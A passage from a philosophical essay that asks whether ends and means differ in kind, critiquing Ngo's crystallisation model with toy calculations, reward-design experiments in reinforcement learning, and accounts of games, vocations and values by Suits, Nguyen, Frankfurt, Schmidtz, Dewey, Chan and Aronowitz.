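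In another of their experiments, the limitation was time. An agent lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, and food appeared in the boxes only during the second half of its life. Of the 54,000 reward functions the researchers tried, the best one favoured opening boxes as well as eating. The agent spent the first half of its life learning to find and open the boxes, so it was ready when the food arrived. Some others made the agent open boxes even more often, but then it spent too little time eating.

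Neither experiment tested short foresight, although Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, make the broader claim that well-designed rewards like these can help agents with limited abilities. There is therefore a good answer to the commenter, which is that additional goals can help a planner that has too little time to learn, or whose model is wrong in ways it can't correct. Singh and colleagues quote two economists, Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about evolution. A creature that fully understood the world would leave the most descendants by caring only about leaving descendants, but any other creature does better if it also cares about things like food and sex.

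This supports Ngo less than it may seem to, because the bird liked novelty from the start. The researchers chose its rewards, as evolution might, and no strategy later turned into a goal. The experiments therefore help explain early values such as curiosity. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) comes a little closer to crystallisation. Its method adjusts an agent's rewards during the agent's life, but the adjustments still serve the designer's goal.

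Singh and his colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree, meaning that some rewarding activities, such as sex, contribute to evolutionary success more directly than others, such as play. This continuum differs from the one in the continuum prediction, because the bird doesn't explore in order to get worms, no matter how directly exploring leads to them.

### What a model has to record about Alice

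If means crystallise, people's own rewards change much as the assistant's distorted version of them does. The fan's queue derives a value of about 96 from the concert. Taken literally, the toy model would add a tenth of this to the queue's own strength each year, raising it from −1 to about 8.6 after the first. She would then choose to stay in the queue forever, since any strength above 1.96 is enough for that.

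Misers may be a little like this, since a person can go on saving money indefinitely but can spend it only once. But true misers are rare, and hardly anyone gives up concerts to queue. As with dull jobs, the toy model makes crystallisation too strong. An assistant would still have to allow for crystallisation. If Alice has come to enjoy vegetables after ten years of eating them for her health, an assistant that attributes her choice entirely to health will also be wrong.

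To see what a single-kind model needs, suppose Alice's neighbour Bob also chooses vegetables, and both give vegetables a total strength of 6 and ice cream 4. Bob's 6 comes entirely from liking vegetables. Alice's 6 is the sum of −2 for the taste, which she dislikes, and 8 for health, because good health is worth 10 to her and she thinks vegetables raise her chance of it by 0.8.

| Situation | Vegetables for Alice | Vegetables for Bob |
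|---|---|---|
| At first | −2 + 0.8 × 10 = 6 | 6 |
| They read that vegetables raise the chance of good health by only 0.1 | −2 + 0.1 × 10 = −1 | 6 |
| A pill gives everyone the same benefit | −2 + 0 × 10 = −2 | 6 |

In the last two situations, Alice switches to ice cream and Bob doesn't. A model that records only that each of them wants vegetables with a strength of 6 can't predict this. Recording how easily something else could replace the vegetables would help with the pill, but not with the news about health. Besides the toy model's own and borrowed strength, a model needs to record which goals the borrowed strength comes from and what the person believes about the connection. It must also allow own strength to be negative, as it is for Alice.

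Ngo could include all of this and still say that every goal is of the same kind, if "power over" means that one goal gives another its strength through a belief. But, as in the toy model, the distinction between terminal and instrumental would still apply to two parts of a goal's strength.

As long as nothing changes, a model without these details may predict Alice's choices perfectly well. If she always acts for the best, even an ideal observer couldn't tell whether she has a bonus of the harmless kind, because it doesn't change what she does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward function that leave the best policies the same. The paper also notes that combining behaviour from several tasks can narrow down what the reward is. Alice's assistant could therefore learn more from a few dinners after she starts taking the pill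 than from another year of dinners before it.

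## Games and vocations: ends adopted for a reason

An assistant like Alice's could watch a woman play chess with a friend and correctly infer that she wants to trap his king. She did not want this before the game and will not want it afterward. She adopted this end deliberately, for the sake of a good evening. People also adopt much longer-lasting ends, such as a career, for a reason, and one might suspect that any end adopted for a reason is really a means.

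### Obstacles on purpose

In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", as quoted in Moontower Meta's *Agency as Art*, a reader's notes on a later book. His longer definition has four parts. The player tries to bring about some state of affairs, such as a ball being in a hole. She uses only the means the rules allow. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball there by hand. She accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

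Suits contrasted games with technical activity, in which people value an end and so pursue it as efficiently as they can. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole would be glad if a stranger dropped it in for her.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Games and the art of agency* adds that people can want to win in two ways. An achievement player values winning, while a striving player temporarily takes on the aim of winning because she wants the struggle. If the chess player is a striving player, she does all she can to beat her friend during a game, but she may refuse to read a book of openings that would let her beat him every week.

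In an interview with the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), Nguyen discusses "stupid games" as proof that striving play is possible. In Twister, for example, the best part is falling over, but it is funny only if the players were trying to stay up. So they need to want to stay up, even though that isn't why they play.

### Why she takes the checkmate

Suppose each further ten minutes of a close game is worth 1 to the chess player, and winning is worth nothing to her apart from the game. She sees a checkmate that would end the game now and a weaker move that would keep it going for another half hour. If she wanted to win only as a means to the struggle, she should play the weaker move and gain 3.

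Hardly anyone absorbed in a game does this. A player who did it habitually would no longer be trying to win, and she would lose the struggle she came for. She can have that struggle only by choosing her moves as if winning mattered in itself. Nguyen calls this a motivational inversion because the striving player takes up an end for the sake of the means, which reverses the usual order.

The aim of winning still depends on her other goals in one respect. If she gets bored, she will suggest stopping, and if her friend feels ill, she will stop trying to checkmate him. Her reason for having the aim affects whether she keeps playing but not which move she makes. Nguyen calls such an aim a disposable end. As Camp quotes him, people can drop one "without doing significant damage to one's enduring value system".

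Camp doubts that games are special in this respect, since people regularly take up knitting, kickboxing or cooking for their health or for company. Nguyen, in *Games Unlike Life*, replies that games are distinctive in regulating which reasons carry over between the game and ordinary life. For example, a friend's bad week gives the chess player a reason to invite him over, but not usually a reason to give away her queen. If Camp is right, the chess player's case matters more to a theory of motivation, because ordinary life is full of ends like hers.

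The toy model doesn't fit disposable ends, which people adopt briefly and then drop. The girl's own interest in mathematics took years to develop and never faded, whereas a chess player develops a strong desire to win within minutes and loses it the same day. Ngo could compare this to hiring someone for one evening, but he describes crystallisation as slower and harder to undo.

### Why it is useful to have ends

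The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1992 that people also need ends that last. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (republished online in 2009), he claims that an end can get value from the means to it, whereas on the familiar picture value passes only from the end to the means. Having a final end is valuable apart from the value of reaching it, he argues, because without any final ends we would have nothing worthwhile to do. He developed the argument in a lecture, *Some Mysteries of Love* (2000).

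We would also be very bored. Frankfurt thinks boredom is more than an unpleasant feeling. A bored person becomes less attentive, stops noticing differences, and in the extreme case falls asleep. He therefore regards the wish to avoid boredom as a form of self-preservation that keeps the mind active rather than the body alive.

Final ends are therefore useful because people hold them as final. Suppose a retired man decides to restore the village canal. He digs for the sake of the canal, but having that goal is also good for him. A cynic could therefore say that the canal is only his means of avoiding boredom.

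Frankfurt answers a similar charge about love. If a man tells a woman that loving her is what makes his life worth living, and she believes him, she is unlikely to conclude that he is using her to feel better. He gets the benefit only to the extent that he cares about her for her own sake, so the benefit can't be what he is after. Korsgaard warns against a related mistake, inferring that anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure.

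This seems right about the logic, but the psychology is less certain because Frankfurt relies on reflection and offers no experiments on people who lack final ends. He also holds that we can't simply choose what to love, although we may be able to arrange circumstances that would make us stop loving something. So he explains why it is good to have ends, but not how anyone could set out to get one.

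### How Kate became a surgeon

In *Choosing Ends* (2008, revised from a 1994 article), Schmidtz tries to explain how someone can adopt an end for a reason. In his example, a teenager named Kate has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to do something. She decides on surgery, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original goal of finding something to do a maieutic end, after the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring other ends.

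Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. If Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, it doesn't follow that she pursues it in order to have a career. Schmidtz may have cultivated his own love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but that doesn't mean he will have no wish to write after he retires. He treats how often the two kinds of reasons differ as an empirical question.

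He also points out that a maieutic end disappears when someone achieves it. If Kate had become a surgeon only for prestige, she would lose her reason to operate when she stopped caring about prestige. But once she has settled on surgery, she is no longer trying to settle on a career, so that can't be what she is operating for.

This argument is weaker than it looks. A family that has built a roof is no longer trying to get one, but the roof is still only a means of keeping dry. Schmidtz accepts that Kate may go on valuing having a career, so a critic can say that surgery is likewise her means of keeping one. The argument also fits poorly with what Schmidtz takes to be the most general maieutic end, finding things to live for, because nobody finishes with that end in the way that Kate finished choosing a career.

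He has a better argument about Kate's marriage. She once wanted to find somebody to love, and used to say there were plenty more fish in the sea. Her husband later dies in a car accident. If her devotion to him were only a means of having someone to live for, it should end at once and she should start looking again. But she stays devoted to him, and for a long time nobody else will do. The patient who needs the only effective drug also refuses substitutes, but only because no other drug would work, whereas Kate refuses other men who might well give her someone to live for.

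The table compares the different cases.

| Case | Reason for taking on the aim | What she aims at afterwards | If the reason disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery for prestige | Prestige | Prestige | She has no reason to continue |
| A game of chess | An absorbing evening | Checkmate | She soon stops |
| Surgery as a vocation | To have a settled career | Operating well | She may well continue |
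| Marriage | To have someone to love | Her husband's good | Her devotion continues |

She pursues the aim for the reason she took it on only in the first case, so adopting an end for a reason doesn't make it instrumental. The chess player is the hardest to classify, because she treats her aim as an end when she chooses a move and as a means when she chooses how to spend Sunday.

### A circle of ends

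Schmidtz also describes how a set of ends might support one another without a highest end. People begin with an instinct to survive. They are more likely to survive if they have something to live for, which gives them a reason to acquire final ends. Once they have those ends, they need to survive to pursue them. He compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind.

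This is the most fully developed version of the circle of goals that a single-kind model would allow. But it relates Kate's goals in two different ways. She sharpens her skills *in order to* operate well, and she *acquired* the aim of operating well in order to have a career. If "power over" covers both relations, Ngo's model can't distinguish a Kate who is devoted to surgery from one who seeks prestige, even though the two will behave differently when the prestige goes.

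Kate also supports only a weakened form of the history prediction. Adopting surgery as a goal served her earlier purpose, but surgery itself did not start as a strategy and later become a goal. Schmidtz extends this to people who never chose an activity, such as jazz guitar, but were gripped by it. Becoming gripped can still serve an end they already had, if it gives them something to live for. By that standard, the woman who loves climbing after one Saturday would fit the history prediction too, as would anyone who loves anything. The broad standard suits Schmidtz's aim of showing how ends could be rational, and he says he isn't describing how everyone's ends arise. But because it fits anything a person might love, it can't predict what people will come to value.

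### Ends that depend on their cost

John Dewey's 1939 book *Theory of Valuation* makes the more radical argument that no end stands outside the chain of means. People form an aim, find out what it takes to achieve it, and revise the aim accordingly. When they achieve it, the result becomes a condition of whatever they do next. Dewey retold Charles Lamb's story about people who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down more houses to get it. He thought it absurd to value the pork without considering the houses burned to produce it.

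The best reply is that considering what an end requires someone to give up means weighing it against other ends. Suppose a man values living in the country at 10 and expects the commute to subtract 4, for a total of 6. He moves, hardly sees his children awake, and decides that the commute subtracts 12. The total is now −2, so he moves back to town. If his office later moved to a village near his old country home, he would return, because he still values living in the country at 10.

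Dewey could answer that two years of commuting might spoil the countryside itself for him, so the 10 would fall too. This does happen, and the children who drew for a certificate may be an example. But an end can change as people learn what it involves without becoming a means to something else. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* finds a gentler version of the idea in Aristotle, in which people fill in the details of a vague end so that it fits as well as possible with their other ends. A mother can work out what a good life for her family would be in this way and still want that life for its own sake.

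### Do people want the means at all?

In a 2004 article, *Are There Extrinsic Desires?*, David Chan tried to remove the instrumental half of the distinction. He argued that we can explain what people do without extrinsic desires, meaning desires for something only because it seems likely to secure something else. In Yudkowsky's example, the woman wants her sister to live and believes that penicillin will help, so she forms an intention to give it. A separate desire for penicillin would add nothing, because if it had its own force, she would be moved by the drug as well as by her sister's life.

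Chan's argument is convincing for Yudkowsky's ideal agent. It is less convincing for creatures that store the value of a means instead of working it out afresh. A rat may go on approaching the light for a while after the food stops. A stored value can explain this, but a current desire for food or a correct belief about where the food is cannot. People probably both store values and work them out afresh, so Chan may be right about the penicillin but wrong about the pensioner who feels a small pleasure whenever his balance grows.

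Even if Chan is right about everyone, this does little to support a single-kind model. All desires would be of one kind, but only because wanting something as a means would count as an intention instead of a desire. Such intentions depend on beliefs, as the spinach eater's plan does. Crystallisation would then turn an intention into a desire, and Ngo wants to avoid such a change of kind. Chan's argument is also hard to combine with Dewey's, because it makes every desire a desire for an end, and Dewey denies that there are pure ends.

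### Meat or dairy?

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz questions both sides' assumption that what a person values is separate from how she divides up the possibilities in front of her. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes that it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" and not "spicy or mild?", which often changes what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her old way of life.

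In reinforcement learning, the set of situations and actions that an agent tells apart is its state space. Learned values attach to these divisions, so an agent can't prefer one window to another if it treats them as the same. A sceptic will say that the divisions merely reflect what the agent wants. That is true of a well-designed robot. One that has to escape from hedge mazes needs a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges needs to know their height. The designer can choose the divisions by calculating

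worth of a set of divisions = expected utility of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

and nothing about the divisions is left over once we know the robot's rewards, its surroundings and its limits.

Aronowitz argues that people are different because their divisions have other sources. Some come from language. Gerwien and von Stutterheim found in 2018 that French speakers watching a film were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Others may come from values a person used to hold, as Masha's does. Aronowitz knows of no study looking for these, but they are likely because memories are slow to update and recalculating every division whenever a value changed would take a lot of computation.

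There is good evidence that people don't derive all their divisions from what they currently want, but it is more doubtful whether the divisions are themselves part of valuing. Aronowitz imagines Hamza, who cares about birds and is buying windows. He compares single with double glazing, although he knows that the coating matters more to birds, and picks a harmful window. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent if he did this regularly. A simpler description is that he cares about birds and plans badly. If someone reminds him about the coating before he pays and he changes his order at once, there was probably nothing wrong with his values. If Masha is reminded that she has given up the rules and still feels uneasy about a cheeseburger, Aronowitz's description fits her better.

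Her argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to find all of a person's values in a list of rewards. But it doesn't show that ends and means are of one kind, and one of her examples counts against the history prediction. Zaid spends so much time with his bird-loving brother that he starts to notice what is good or bad for birds, which gives him some reason to start caring about them. If he does, his concern will have come from a habit of attention he picked up around his brother, and it won't have started as a strategy for anything.

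### Goals that bargain

A commenter agreed with Ngo that goals can bargain, but objected that each new compromise goal competes with the old ones. Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week and two goals, writing and seeing her brother. An hour spent on either goal alone is worth 1 to that goal. An hour spent writing a family history with her brother is worth 0.7 to her writing and 0.8 to seeing him, so the compromise serves both goals better than splitting her time evenly, as Ngo suggests. But she may come to care about the history for itself and spend some of those hours alone in archives, which helps neither original goal. The history then competes with them, as the commenter objected.

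| How she spends the week | Writing | Brother |
|---|---|---|
| Five hours on each | 5 | 5 |
| Ten hours on the history together | 7 | 8 |
| Eight hours together, two in archives | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Six hours together, four in archives | 4.2 | 4.8 |

The compromise benefits both goals as long as the archives take less than about 2.9 hours. If they take longer, her writing suffers, and if they take more than 3.75 hours, both goals would have been better served without the history.

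The commenter could still ask why she should care about the history for itself, since she would get 7 and 8 by treating it purely as a means. Perhaps, as with games, the work goes well only if she is absorbed in it, which is a better answer than Ngo's comparison with new employees. If caring about the history made each shared hour worth 1 to both goals, then eight hours together and two in archives would give 8 and 8, which is better for her writing and no worse for her brother. Whether a new end is worth having then depends on how much better people do something when they care about it, which will vary by activity.

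Ngo's suggestion also has a difficulty that the commenter didn't raise. Suppose the woman wants a car only so that she can visit her brother. If writing, her brother and the car each get one vote on how she spends her time, her brother in effect gets two of the three. If he moves in next door, the car should lose its vote, but writing should not. To bargain fairly, she has to know which goals she holds only for the sake of other goals. Ngo could count only the strength that a goal doesn't get from other goals, but that would use the distinction between ends and means to decide which goals get a vote.
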